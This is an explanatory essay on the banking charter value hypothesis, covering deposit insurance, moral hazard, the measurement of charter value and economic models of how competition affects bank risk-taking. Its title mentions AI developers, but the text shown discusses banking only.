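# The charter value hypothesis: whether limiting entry made banks take fewer risks, and whether it would do the same for AI developers

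## What is a bank charter worth, and where does the value come from?

The charter value hypothesis is the claim in banking economics that a bank protected from new competitors earns extra profits, and that its owners take fewer risks because they would lose those profits if the bank failed. It implies that letting in more competitors makes banks more likely to fail.

The idea became prominent as an explanation for the bank failures of the 1980s, when an average of almost 100 American banks failed each year, the highest rate in half a century. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether growing competition had reduced the value of bank charters and so led banks to hold riskier assets and less capital. Economists still disagree about whether it did. Limits on where banks could operate kept competitors out, but they also kept banks small and dependent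 on one local economy. Kroszner and Strahan (2014), in *Regulation and Deregulation of the US Banking Industry*, conclude that banks became less risky once those limits were lifted. Economists also dispute how to measure charter value, because the usual measure is a share-price ratio that can change for reasons unrelated to competition.

### Deposits, capital and the insurer

A charter is a government's permission to operate as a bank. In the United States, a bank's founders can apply to the Comptroller of the Currency, an official in the Treasury, for a national charter, or to a state agency for a state charter. A state bank that wants federal deposit insurance also needs a federal regulator's approval. Most businesses don't need comparable permission; anyone with money and a lease can open a restaurant beside an existing one. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Studies in Banking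 Competition and the Banking Structure* (1966) states that "bank charters are valuable because they are limited in supply."

A bank makes money from the gap between the interest it pays on deposits and the higher interest it charges on loans. It can pay depositors less than the market rate because they also want safety, quick access to their money and a branch nearby. The gap has to cover staff, branches, bad loans and the return the owners could have earned elsewhere. Anything left over is rent, which is profit beyond what the bank needs to stay in business.

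Suppose a bank holds $100 million of loans, financed with $94 million of deposits and $6 million of its owners' money. The $6 million is its equity capital, and its capital ratio is 6 percent. If $4 million of the loans go bad, the owners bear the whole loss. If $10 million go bad, the owners lose only their $6 million, because they have limited liability, and the depositors or whoever guaranteed the deposits lose the other $4 million.

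Since 1934 that guarantor has been the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors of a failed bank up to a limit. The limit was $2,500 for the first six months, $5,000 from July 1934 and, after several increases, $100,000 from 1980. Insurance removes depositors' reason to join a run on a bank, but also their reason to ask what the bank is doing with their money. Until 1993, the FDIC charged every bank the same rate per dollar of deposits, however risky its loans.

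The result is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. Suppose the owners of the bank above can choose between two sets of loans, ignoring interest on the deposits. The safe loans will be worth $102 million for certain in a year, which leaves the owners $8 million after they repay depositors. The risky loans are equally likely to be worth $115 million or $85 million, so their average value is lower, at $100 million. But the owners collect $21 million if the risky loans succeed and nothing if they fail, an average of $10.5 million, which is more than they would get from the safe loans. If the risky loans fail, the insurer pays the $9 million shortfall, but under a flat rate it charges the same premium for either choice.

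The owners hold a put option, a right to sell something at a fixed price however far its market price has dropped. If the bank's loans go bad, they can in effect hand them to the insurer, which takes over the bank's debt to its depositors. Park and Peristiani estimated the level of risk at which this option outweighs the charter. They found that even in the troubled years 1986–92, the incentive to take more risk was mainly confined to a small fraction of very risky banks.

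This problem was known early. Eight American states set up deposit insurance schemes between 1907 and 1917, and according to Kroszner and Strahan all eight collapsed in the 1920s because their banks took excessive risks. Critics raised the point when Congress debated federal insurance. Yet Keeley observed that the federal scheme seemed to work remarkably well for most of its first fifty years, with serious problems appearing only in the early 1980s. Owners had been tempted to take excessive risks all along, so something must have been holding them back. Supervision is one possible explanation, although numerical minimums for the capital ratio arrived only in the 1980s. Keeley's explanation was the value of the bank's charter.

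### Putting a number on it

Charter value is the present value of the future profits, in excess of all costs including the cost of capital, that a bank's owners would lose if it closed. Many authors call it franchise value, and it is not listed on the bank's balance sheet. If a bank will earn $2 million a year in excess of all its costs indefinitely, its charter is worth $20 million at a discount rate of 10 percent.

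Investors pay for it, though, when they buy the bank's shares. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, therefore followed Keeley in using a version of Tobin's q, the market value of a firm's assets divided by what it would cost to replace them:

q = (E + L) / (A − goodwill)

Here E is the market value of the bank's equity (share price times number of shares), L is the book value of its liabilities, and A is the book value of its assets. Goodwill is the premium over book value that the bank paid for businesses it bought. It is charter value the bank has purchased, so replacement cost must exclude it. If the market values a bank's assets at $520 million and they would cost $500 million to replace, the charter is worth $20 million and q is 1.04. At a bank whose assets would cost $1 billion to replace, the same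 $20 million gives a q of 1.02.

Small differences in q matter because banks have so little equity. The New York sample covered more than 100 publicly traded bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks) from 1986 to 1994. Their q averaged 1.02 and their capital averaged 6 percent of assets, so the owners of a typical company had roughly $2 of charter value at stake for every $6 of book capital. For a bank with 6 percent capital, a fall in q from 1.04 to 1.00 cuts the amount its owners stand to lose by two-fifths.

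The measure has faults. It exists only for companies with traded shares, which leaves out most small banks. It also includes the value of underpriced deposit insurance, which rises with risk. Demsetz and colleagues point out that this makes the hypothesis harder to confirm, because it raises q at risky banks, where the hypothesis predicts a low q. Another fault has the opposite effect. Book values record what a bank paid for its assets, so when loans go bad, the share price drops before the book value does, and q falls. A low q may therefore reflect risks the bank took years ago rather than the competition it faces.

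Figures for 1990 suggest that this problem arises in practice. Furlong and Kwan (2006), in *Sources of Bank Charter Value*, used the ratio of the market value of equity to its book value, which is closely related to q. They found that by the middle of that year more than half of the listed bank holding companies had a ratio below one, which would mean that their charters had negative value. It is hard to see how a licence to take deposits could be worth less than nothing, so losses that the accounts had not yet recognised probably explain at least part of the shortfall.

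### Protection and skill

Demsetz and colleagues divide charter value into two parts by origin. The market-related part comes from rules that limit competition. It differs from one town or state to another, but all the banks in one market share in it. The bank-related part comes from an individual bank's own advantages, such as lower costs than its rivals, a branch network that customers like, or knowledge of its borrowers. A bank that has lent to a company for ten years has private information about whether the company repays, so it can lend to that company more cheaply than a new lender could. Some authors use "charter value" only for the market-related part, reasoning that this is what an investor would pay just for the right to open a bank in a protected market.

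The distinction matters for policy because a government that restricts entry can raise only the first part, while Tobin's q combines the two. If high-q banks turn out to be safer, the reason might be that protected banks are careful, or that well-managed banks are both profitable and careful. Only the first explanation would be an argument for restricting entry.

A bank's cheap deposits may reflect a lack of local rivals or a service that people value, and their worth also depends on interest rates. When market rates are close to zero, a bank saves almost nothing by paying depositors less than the market rate, but it still has to pay for its branches. When market rates rise and deposit rates lag behind, the saving grows. *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force* (2024), an Economic Letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, cites an estimate that the deposit business of American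 banks was worth about $1.7 trillion in 2023, nearly enough to offset the $1.75 trillion of unrealised losses that rising rates had caused on their loans and securities. Rising interest rates produced that gain, not a change in the rules on entry. The value lasts only while depositors stay. Silicon Valley Bank lost the value of its uninsured deposits when those depositors fled, and it failed in March 2023.

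### How the United States limited competition

The oldest American limits had little to do with safety. In the nineteenth century, states earned fees and taxes only from the banks they chartered, so they kept out banks chartered elsewhere. Many also confined each bank to one city, one county or a single office. The McFadden Act of 1927 confirmed that states could impose their branching rules on national banks.

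Congress added two more kinds of limit during the Depression. Many people blamed the bank failures on "excess competition" for deposits in the 1920s, which they believed had driven banks to buy bad securities to earn the interest they were promising. The Banking Act of 1933 therefore banned interest on demand deposits (checking accounts) and required the Federal Reserve to cap rates on savings and time deposits, which it did through Regulation Q. The Banking Act of 1935 then gave federal officials discretion over entry. To get federal insurance, the founders of a new bank had to persuade these officials that the community needed one.

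That test seems to have kept many banks from opening. Peltzman (1965), in *Entry in commercial banking*, estimated that it cut the rate of entry by at least half. His method was flawed because it adjusted for bank profits as though they were independent of entry, when restricting entry is meant to raise them. But a simple count of new and reopened banks shows a similar drop, from about 1.7 percent of existing banks a year between 1921 and 1935 (excluding the chaotic years 1933 and 1934) to 0.7 percent a year from 1936 to 1962.

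The rate ceilings, by contrast, had relatively little impact until the late 1960s, according to Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025). In 1936, for example, banks could pay up to 2½ percent on savings deposits, while Treasury bills paid under a quarter of one percent. Even a ceiling that binds creates lasting extra profit only if entry is restricted too. Otherwise new banks enter to share the cheap deposits, and banks compete for customers in other ways until the extra profit is gone. American banks competed by handing out toasters and umbrellas and providing checking services below cost.

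Banks had been getting around state limits on branching by forming holding companies that owned separate banks in several states. The last major barrier, the Douglas Amendment to the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, stopped a holding company from buying a bank in another state unless that state's law expressly allowed it, and no state's law did. Many states also restricted branching within their borders. As late as 1970, only twelve let banks open branches anywhere in the state.

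### How the limits wore away

Regulators loosened chartering before the other rules. James Saxon, who became Comptroller in late 1961, held that regulators should not protect banks from more efficient rivals, and between 1962 and 1983 banks opened at about the same average rate as in 1921–35. Higher profits could have attracted some of the new banks, but are unlikely to have kept doing so for twenty years. If chartering was no longer much of a barrier by the 1960s, any protection that banks lost in the 1970s and 1980s must have come mostly from the other rules.

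Competition from outside banking eroded those rules. As interest rates climbed in the 1970s, money market mutual funds, which Regulation Q did not cover, offered savers a market return, a steady $1 share price and the ability to write checks. Commercial banks' share of the assets of American financial institutions fell from 34.8 percent in 1980 to 25.4 percent in 1993, according to figures compiled by Kroszner and Strahan, while the share of mutual funds and other investment companies rose from 3.6 to 14.9 percent. Congress voted in 1980 to phase out the interest rate ceilings on savings and time deposits by 1986, and sped up the process in 1982. The ban on interest for demand deposits lasted until 2011. Removing the ceilings let banks win savers back from the funds but also made them bid against one another for deposits.

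States loosened their geographic limits on banks one by one. Between 1970 and 1994, thirty-eight states relaxed their branching rules. Maine offered in 1978 to admit holding companies from any state that would admit Maine's, but no state took up the offer for four years. Alaska and New York passed similar laws in 1982, and by 1992 every state except Hawaii had done the same. The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 let banking companies buy banks anywhere in the country and made branching across state lines possible.

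Bank shareholders did well as the last interstate barriers were coming down, which suggests that protection was not the main source of charter value. Furlong and Kwan found that the typical ratio of market to book equity had recovered to its mid-1980s level by 1993 and then surged until 1997. By the end of 2003, virtually every listed bank holding company had a ratio above one. Furlong and Kwan attribute a good deal of the rise to a favourable economy and also credit improved efficiency.

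## Why would a valuable charter make a bank more careful?

The first case is a bank that will exist for only one year, so its owners have no later profits to protect. In the earlier example, flat-rate deposit insurance led the owners to prefer risky loans, which would be worth either $115 million or $85 million, to safe loans worth $102 million. The owners also gain more by putting in less of their own money. With $6 million of capital, their average gain from the risky loans is $4.5 million. With $3 million of capital and $97 million of deposits, they collect $18 million if the loans succeed and nothing if they fail. They collect $9 million on average, which is $6 million more than they put in. The loans cost $100 million and are worth $100 million on average, so the whole gain comes from the insurer.

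More capital has the opposite effect. The safe loans gain the owners $2 million however much capital they put in. Once they put in more than $11 million, they bear enough of the possible loss to prefer the safe loans.

One-period models of this kind predict that insured banks in a competitive market will take as much risk, and hold as little capital, as their regulators permit. This prediction is hard to reconcile with the fifty mostly stable years after Congress created deposit insurance. Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, argued that the standard view ignored the charter, which the owners lose if the bank becomes insolvent.

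### Adding the future

Suppose a careful bank earns a rent of m every year, and its owners value a dollar received next year at d dollars today. Its charter is worth

V = m + dm + d²m + … = m / (1 − d)

In any year the owners can gamble instead. The gamble pays them G with probability p. Otherwise it pays them nothing, the regulator closes the bank, and the charter is gone. A careful year is worth m + dV to the owners, counting the charter they still hold at the end of it. A year of gambling is worth p(G + dV). They stay careful if the first is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

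(1 − p)dV ≥ pG − m

The left side is the charter value they expect to lose by gambling, and the right side is the extra profit they expect to make this year.

Suppose the gamble succeeds nine times in ten (p = 0.9) and pays 1 more than careful banking (G = m + 1). The table shows which option the owners choose at different levels of rent and patience.

| Rent (m) | Discount factor (d) | Charter value (V) | Expected loss of charter | Expected gain this year | Choice |
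|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Careful |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | Indifferent |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.85 | Gamble |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | Gamble |

If new competitors cut the rent from 1 to 0.5, the same owners switch from careful banking to gambling for the same extra prize, as the charter value hypothesis predicts.

Gambling is worse for society than careful banking at either level of rent. If the insurer loses 15 when the bank fails, gambling has an expected cost to the insurer of 1.5 a year. At a rent of 1, gambling then produces 0.9 × 2 − 1.5 = 0.3 on average, while careful banking produces 1. At a rent of 0.5, gambling produces −0.15 and careful banking produces 0.5. These totals exclude the lost charter because the regulator can give it to someone else. The owners' condition for gambling doesn't include the insurer's loss, so they would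 make the same choice if that loss were 5 or 500. A charter therefore protects the public only when its value happens to be large enough compared with the prize from gambling.

### A sudden switch

Marcus found that a bank's best policy could be either extreme caution or extreme risk, and that extreme risk was more likely to be the best policy as the value of the charter fell. He warned that deregulation could lead to more insolvencies by making entry easier, unless the government acted to offset this. Keeley later tested that prediction on American banks.

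Marcus took the value of the charter as given. But a charter's value depends partly on how the bank will behave, since a bank that gambles every year will probably not be around to collect many years of rent. Suarez (1994), in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, worked out the two together. The bank in his model is the only one in its local deposit market. Each period it chooses how many deposits to take, how much capital to hold and how risky its assets will be, and the regulator closes it if its assets turn out to be worth less than its deposits. The value of the bank, v, is then the largest value it can achieve of

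this period's expected profit + (probability of survival × v) / (1 + r)

where r is the interest rate. Because v appears in its own definition, Suarez had to solve for the value and the policy at once.

In the model's solution, the bank takes no risk if v is above a critical value, and otherwise takes all the risk that the rules allow and holds the minimum capital. Once its owners have accepted some chance of losing the charter, they may as well get everything they can out of the insurance. Competition can therefore reduce the charter's value for years without visibly changing the bank's behaviour, until one more small loss of rent makes the bank switch to taking the maximum risk. Suarez thought this might explain why American thrifts got into trouble so suddenly after decades of calm. A whole industry would change more gradually than a single bank, because banks differ in market power and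 those with the least would switch first.

I would not rely heavily on the all-or-nothing result. *On Flexibility, Capital Structure, and Investment Decisions for the Insured Bank* (Ritchken, Thomson and colleagues, 1991) gets the same result when owners choose their assets once, but finds that intermediate levels of risk can be best when owners can change their assets before the next audit. The direction of the charter's effect on risk is the same in both cases.

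Suarez also noticed that gambling can raise a bank's share price, which is a problem for anyone who measures charter value by share prices. In the worked example, a careful bank with a rent of 0.5 is worth 5. If it gambles every year, it is worth about 7.1 to its owners, although it will more likely than not fail within seven years. If regulators had banned the gamble and then allowed it, the bank's market value and Tobin's q would both rise just as it became dangerous.

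### How strong the deterrent has to be

When the gamble pays a fixed amount more than careful banking, prudence requires a charter worth at least p/(1 − p) times that extra amount. With p = 0.9 that is nine times, which is why the switch in the table comes at a charter value of 9.

A valuable charter makes a bank careful only if the bank expects its rents to last. A bank that earns 1 this year but expects a change in the law to make its charter worthless next year has nothing to protect, so it gambles. Even a small chance of such a change matters for a bank near the threshold. If there is a one-in-fifty chance each year that the charter becomes worthless, a rent of 1 a year gives the charter a value of only about 8.5, which is too little to keep the bank from gambling.

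Owners also have to care about later years. At d = 0.5, the bank with a rent of 1 has a charter worth 2, and it would need a rent of 4.5 to stay careful. Such a low discount factor means extreme impatience if a period is a year, but a much smaller change can be enough to make the bank gamble. A discount factor of 0.9 means owners require a return of about 11 percent a year. If they start requiring 14 percent, the charter is worth about 8 and the bank gambles. Suarez gets the same result from higher interest rates, which reduce the present value of future rents. In his model, the gap between market rates and deposit rates stays almost unchanged. But when deposit rates lag behind market rates, as they did in 2023, higher market rates can also raise the rent.

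Charter value also deters gambling only if the prize is not too big. Doubling the prize from 1 to 2 doubles the charter value needed, from 9 to 18. In *Capital Requirements, Market Power, and Risk-Taking in Banking*, Repullo (2002) shows that a sufficiently attractive gamble will tempt banks even if they pay depositors no interest. Suppose safe loans earn 4 percent, the owners require 10 percent on their money, and the gamble wipes out the bank's assets one year in twenty. On Repullo's formula, a bank paying no interest would still gamble if success brought a return of more than about 6.3 percent.

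Rare disasters are the hardest to deter. If the gamble fails one year in a hundred instead of one in ten, and the extra prize is still 1, the charter must be worth 99 to deter the bank. A bank with a charter worth 10 would take that gamble, and society would be worse off if the loss on failure were more than 98.

### Banks that are already failing

The example so far assumes a healthy bank that is certain to survive if it is careful. Suppose instead that bad loans have made the bank insolvent, so that a careful year would end in closure and leave the owners with nothing. If the charter of a solvent bank is worth 10, a gamble with a one-in-twenty chance of restoring solvency is worth at least 0.05 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.45 to the owners, however much it costs the insurer. A valuable charter now makes gambling more attractive, because the owners can keep the charter only if the gamble succeeds. Ritchken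 and colleagues find that owners in this position may even choose projects that lose money on average, provided the results vary enough.

In one example, a barely solvent bank has assets of 100, deposits of 99 and a charter worth about 6. There are two periods before the next audit, and in each one risky assets are equally likely to gain or lose 20 percent. The best reported plan is to put seven-eighths of the money into risky assets at the start. If the bet wins, the bank has 117.5, moves everything into safe assets and keeps its charter. If it loses, the bank has 82.5 and is deeply insolvent, so it stakes everything on a second bet. Winning that bet would bring it back to 99, just enough to cover its deposits. The plan is worth 13.7 to the owners, compared with 6.9 if the bank held only safe assets throughout. The more chances owners have to adjust their bets between audits, the more they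 can take from the deposit insurer.

Park and Peristiani, in *Are Bank Shareholders Enemies of Regulators*, estimated that the insurance option starts to outweigh the charter when a bank's chance of failure reaches about 17 percent a year. Roughly 3 percent of the bank holding companies they studied were riskier than that. They looked for the level of risk at which Tobin's q stopped falling as failure became more likely. Tobin's q kept falling up to a higher level of risk at companies with a strong base of loyal depositors, whose charters were presumably worth more. Unrecognised loan losses could explain some of the fall, although Park and Peristiani adjusted for delinquent loans.

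### What happens to the owners

The deterrent also depends on what regulators do with a failed bank. In the worked example, the bank with a rent of 1 is careful only because its owners are certain to lose the charter if it fails. If they think there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the regulator will let them keep it, they gamble. Forbearance, which means letting an insolvent institution stay open, therefore weakens the incentive to be careful at healthy banks as well as at the insolvent one.

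Suarez found that a milder concession can do the same damage. Suppose the regulator lets the owners of an insolvent bank keep it if they pay in enough to cover the shortfall, which saves the insurer money when they do. Suppose also that a failed gamble is equally likely to leave a shortfall of 3 or 27, which still averages 15. The bank's future is worth 9 to its owners (0.9 × 10), so they will pay 3 to keep it but not 27. Gambling is now worth 0.9 × 11 + 0.05 × 6 = 10.2 to them, while staying careful is worth 10. Under the strict rule, gambling was worth only 9.9. The concession therefore leads the bank to gamble, and the insurer faces a possible loss of 27 that the strict rule would have prevented. In Suarez's model, the bank takes the maximum risk under this concession, whatever the capital requirement, unless its market power is very large relative to interest rates.

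If regulators are afraid to close the largest banks, their owners can't lose the charter, and even very large rents won't make them careful. Suarez proposes that, rather than close such a bank, the regulator take it over, pay the old shareholders only its remaining net worth, excluding the value of the charter, and sell it as a going concern. The old owners would lose the charter, but the business would survive, and the sale price would cover some or all of the cost of the rescue.

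### Rivalry for deposits

Competition among real banks is less than perfect. If it were perfect, banks would earn no rent and their charters would be worth nothing. Suarez points out that the threat of closure would then have no effect.

Matutes and Vives (2000), in *Imperfect competition, risk taking, and regulation in banking*, model two banks that depositors regard as partial substitutes. Suppose loans earn 10 percent on average and depositors could get 4 percent elsewhere. When depositors are uninsured and can see the banks' risks, a bank with no effective rival expects to keep a margin of 3 percentage points. On a scale where 0 means no effective rivalry and 1 means the banks are identical to depositors, the margin falls to 2 points at 0.5, about half a point at 0.9, and zero at 1. Competition for deposits also makes failure more likely even if the loans don't change, because the loans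 have to earn more to cover what the bank has promised depositors. With flat-rate insurance and close rivalry, banks promise depositors more than their loans earn on average, which they can do because they keep the promise only when the loans do well.

Matutes and Vives study a single period, so their banks have no future rents to lose. Repullo models banks that compete for deposits indefinitely. The banks are spaced around a circle, and depositors face travel costs to reach a distant one. Doubling the number of banks halves both the margin and each bank's deposits, so each charter is worth a quarter as much. But having fewer deposits also makes the gamble smaller, so the weaker incentive to be careful comes from the narrower margin.

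Repullo also finds that, for a range of margins, the banks could all be careful or all gamble, so a bank's prudence can depend on its rivals' behaviour as well as on its own charter. If every other bank is gambling and bidding up deposit rates, a careful bank has to match those rates or lose its depositors, and caution may no longer be more profitable.

### Is deposit insurance to blame?

The condition for prudence requires only that someone other than the owners bears part of the loss. Limited liability is enough to meet this requirement, but whether owners are then tempted to take more risk depends on how much of the bank's risk depositors can see.

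If the depositors at the bank with a rent of 1 are uninsured, they bear the loss of 15. If they can see that the bank is gambling, they will demand about 1.67 more when it succeeds, to make up for the one-in-ten chance of that loss. The owners' prize then falls from 2 to about 0.33, so the gamble isn't worth taking even if the charter is worth nothing. But depositors who can't see what the bank is doing can only charge for the risk they expect. The bank pays that rate whether it gambles or not, so gambling remains tempting. Matutes and Vives find that uninsured banks whose risks are hidden take the maximum risk, just as banks with flat-rate insurance do. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, whose condition for prudence has the same form, also report in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* that their main results hold without insurance.

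Under flat-rate deposit insurance, banks take the maximum risk even when everyone can see it, because insured depositors have no reason to react. In principle, the insurer could react instead by charging each bank a fair price for its risk. In the model of Matutes and Vives, this removes the bank's reason to prefer risky assets, but only if the insurer sets the premium after the bank has chosen its assets. If the insurer sets the premium first, the bank again takes the maximum risk.

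## How could protection from competition make banks riskier instead?

So far we have assumed that the bank chooses how risky its loans are. But most bank loans finance someone else's project, and the borrower usually decides how to run it. Borrowers also have limited liability, so if a protected bank charges them higher interest, they may take more risk, even though the bank would rather they didn't.

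Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) modeled this possibility in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*. In an earlier version, *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (De Nicolo and Boyd, 2003), they argued that the older theory had done practical harm by turning regulators and central bankers against competition and encouraging anti-competitive mergers as a response to banking instability.

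### Borrowers who owe more

Suppose a firm borrows a dollar at an interest rate of r and chooses the probability x that its project will fail. A successful project earns 0.5 + 0.5x before interest, so riskier projects pay more when they work. If the project fails, the firm earns nothing and pays no interest. The firm chooses x to maximise

(1 − x)(0.5 + 0.5x − r) = 0.5(1 − x²) − r(1 − x)

The first term on the right is the project's expected profit, which is highest when x is zero, so a firm using its own money would take no risk. The second term is the interest the firm expects to pay. A small increase in risk lowers expected profit by x and expected interest by r, per unit of added risk, so the firm adds risk until x = r. Raising the loan rate from 4 to 8 percent therefore raises the share of projects that fail from 4 to 8 percent.

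The firm gains little from the extra risk. At a loan rate of 8 percent, it expects to earn 42.32 cents per dollar borrowed if it lets its chance of failure rise to 8 percent, compared with 42.24 cents if it keeps that chance at 4 percent. If the bank loses 45 cents of each dollar lent to a failed project, the rise in risk cuts its expected income from 5.9 cents to 3.8 cents per dollar lent. That is still more than the 2 cents it would expect at a loan rate of 4 percent, so a bank with no close rivals charges the higher rate and accepts more defaults.

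In Boyd and de Nicoló's model, all of a bank's loans succeed or fail together, so the bank is exactly as likely to fail as its borrowers are. Competition lowers loan rates, which makes borrowers more careful and banks safer.

Their result depends on the bank having no control over the borrower's risk. In the example, the bank loses about 2 cents so that the firm can gain less than a tenth of a cent, so the bank has a strong reason to inspect the firm's plans or write limits into the loan contract. *Does Competition Make Banks More Risk-Seeking?* (Arping, 2014) cites work by Wagner showing that the result can reverse when banks also influence how risky their loans are.

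Higher loan rates may not always make borrowers take more risk, either. In *Bank Competition and Risk-Taking under Market Integration*, Dam and Sengupta (2020) let firms choose how much to invest, with each extra dollar adding less output than the one before. In their model, higher rates can lead firms to choose safer or riskier projects, depending on whether the percentage gain in output from investing 1 percent more grows or shrinks as the firm invests more.

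Dam and Sengupta also question whether opening a market to outside banks always lowers loan rates. When two regions merge their banking markets, each bank gains rivals but also gains potential customers. If the merger adds borrowers faster than depositors, demand for loans grows more than the money available to lend, and loan rates can rise. Removing American branching limits merged markets in this way, so its effect on loan rates could have differed between states.

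### Borrowers who repay

A higher loan rate also brings the bank more money from the borrowers who do repay. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2008), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, added this effect to Boyd and de Nicoló's model. The effect doesn't influence bank failures when every loan defaults at once, because no borrowers are left to pay the extra interest.

Suppose the bank has no capital and its deposits cost it nothing. If a share z of its loans default, it collects r on each of the others and loses 0.45 on each default. It survives as long as

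(1 − z)r ≥ 0.45z, or z ≤ r / (r + 0.45)

The bank can survive a default rate of about 8 percent when its loan rate is 4 percent, and about 15 percent when its loan rate is 8 percent. Doubling the loan rate doubles the average number of defaults and nearly doubles the number the bank can absorb.

Which change matters more depends on how far defaults coincide. A standard credit-risk formula assumes that each borrower's fate depends partly on a shock that hits everyone, such as a recession, and partly on the borrower's own luck. The correlation ρ measures the weight of the common shock. If z is now the highest default rate the bank can survive, its probability of failure is

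Φ[(Φ⁻¹(x) − √(1 − ρ) Φ⁻¹(z)) / √ρ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a bank with a very large number of loans, the results are as follows.

| Correlation of defaults | Chance of bank failure at a 4% loan rate | Chance of bank failure at an 8% loan rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| 0.2 | 13.0% | 14.1% |
| 0.5 | 14.0% | 17.0% |
| 1 (all together) | 4% | 8% |

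When defaults are independent, the default rate stays close to its average, and the bank can easily absorb losses at that rate. If defaults are slightly correlated, the extra interest a protected bank earns slightly exceeds its losses from the extra defaults, so it is safer. At higher correlations the protected bank is riskier, as Boyd and de Nicoló predicted.

Martinez-Miera and Repullo found that the relation between competition and bank failure is generally U-shaped. The reason is that the default rate a bank can survive falls to zero as competition pushes the loan rate, r, down towards the rate the bank pays on deposits. If deposits cost 2 percent, for example, the bank can survive a default rate of at most (r − 0.02) / (r + 0.45).

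| Loan rate | Chance of failure, correlation 0.2 | Chance of failure, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 27% |
| 12% | 22% | 23% |
| 6% | 26% | 22% |
| 3% | 45% | 27% |

When a bank faces little competition and charges 20 percent on loans, some competition makes it safer, because lower rates lead fewer borrowers to default and the bank still has a wide margin. When it charges 3 percent, it earns almost nothing on good loans to cover its losses on bad ones, so further competition makes it much more fragile. The risk of failure therefore follows a U shape, with its lowest point at a loan rate between these extremes. That rate is lower when defaults are more correlated, so competition can go further before it makes the bank riskier.

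These chances of failure are much higher than a real bank's, mostly because this bank has no capital. Adding capital also changes the comparison between loan rates. If deposits are free again and the bank has the 6 percent capital ratio of the earlier examples, it can survive a default rate of about 20 percent at the low loan rate and 26 percent at the high one. With a correlation of 0.2, its chance of failure is 1.2 percent at the low rate and 3.0 percent at the high rate. Capital now absorbs most of the losses, so the extra interest adds less protection and the extra defaults matter more.

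But the example also assumes that borrowers react strongly, with defaults doubling when the loan rate doubles. If defaults rose from 4 percent to less than about 5.8 percent, the bank with capital would be safer at the high loan rate. We can't tell from theory alone how strongly real borrowers react.

### Profits as a base for borrowing

Some very profitable institutions took enormous risks before the 2008 crisis. The Swiss bank UBS earned more than 30 percent a year on the capital in its wealth management business. Within two years it built up a large portfolio of credit derivatives, and it lost over $50 billion in 2008. *Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking* (Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2019) explains such cases by dropping the assumption that a gamble has a fixed size. A profitable bank has more to lose, but lenders will also lend it more, so it can gamble on a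 larger scale.

Suppose a bank has a core business of $100 million in loans, financed entirely by deposits. It can't expand this business, because its profit comes from knowing its existing customers, but it can borrow to buy securities. Lenders charge interest only to cover risk. Safe securities earn 1 percent. Risky ones earn 8 percent nine times in ten and otherwise become worthless, so on average they lose money. Those who lend for the securities hold collateral for 60 percent of what they lend, and charge about 4.4 percent if the bank buys risky ones. They stop lending once the bank's expected profit falls to 10 percent of its assets, because below that, its owner would gain more from looting the bank than from running it.

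If the core business earns $12 million, the owner gains from gambling on risky securities only if the bank can buy at least $55 million of them. Lenders will fund only $12 million, so the bank buys safe securities instead. If the core business earns $20 million, the owner has more to lose, and the minimum purchase that makes gambling worthwhile rises to $91 million. But lenders will now fund $118 million, so the bank gambles. If the gamble fails, the new lenders seize about $71 million in collateral. The depositors, who are owed $100 million, are left with $49 million unless an insurer pays the rest.

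The core business stays safe throughout. Martynova and colleagues find that a bank with access to risky securities may even run its core business more carefully, because it needs the core profit to borrow against. An examiner who checked only the quality of the bank's ordinary loans could therefore miss the risk from its securities.

As evidence, Martynova and colleagues compare American and European banks that had more than $50 billion of assets in 2006. The banks that had been most profitable in 1995–2000 tended to lose more of their equity value in 2007–09, and the pattern was stronger among banks that had grown quickly in between. The profits were measured so early that they probably didn't come from the same risks that later caused the losses. But the comparison is a scatterplot that doesn't adjust for other differences between banks, and it covers profits from any source. Martynova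 and colleagues suggest that profits from restricted competition would have the same effect.

Protection can make a bank riskier in this way only if lenders are willing to finance its expansion. In the model, a strict enough limit on borrowing relative to equity stops the gamble, because the bank can't make it large enough to be worthwhile. American banks before the 1970s had fewer opportunities for this kind of gamble than UBS had in 2006, so protection could have made them careful even if it would make a modern bank with easy access to securities markets reckless.

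### Comfortable managers and expected rescues

A charter deters risk only if the people who choose the risks care about losing it. Corbae and Levine (2019), in *Competition, Stability, and Efficiency in the Banking Industry*, model a bank whose manager is more impatient than its shareholders. If the shareholders value a dollar received next year at δ and the manager values it at β, and the bank survives each year with probability s, the bank's value to the manager is a fraction

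(1 − δs) / (1 − βs)

of its value to the shareholders, apart from differences in how they split each year's profit. Take a bank that is certain to survive, with δ = 0.9 and β = 0.5. The fraction is one-fifth, so a charter worth 10 to the shareholders deters the manager only as much as a charter worth 2 would. Corbae and Levine still find that competition makes banks more fragile. Their proposed remedy is to tighten limits on borrowing and give managers a larger stake in the bank's long-run value, rather than to restrict competition.

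Protection can also make managers less attentive. A protected firm can survive for years while controlling its costs and checking its customers badly, which would put a firm with strong rivals out of business. Economists call this the "quiet life", and Arping cites a model by Schmidt in which market power makes managers complacent by removing the threat of liquidation. This plausibly happened in American banking. Researchers cited by Dam and Sengupta argue that branching limits allowed inefficient banks to survive, and that some of these banks improved or sold themselves to better-run ones after the limits ended.

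Slack can make a bank riskier even when its manager has no wish to gamble. A complacent manager may value a secure job enough to avoid obvious risks, but still approve loans that nobody examined properly and let high costs use up the margin. More competition would help by replacing bad managers or making them work harder.

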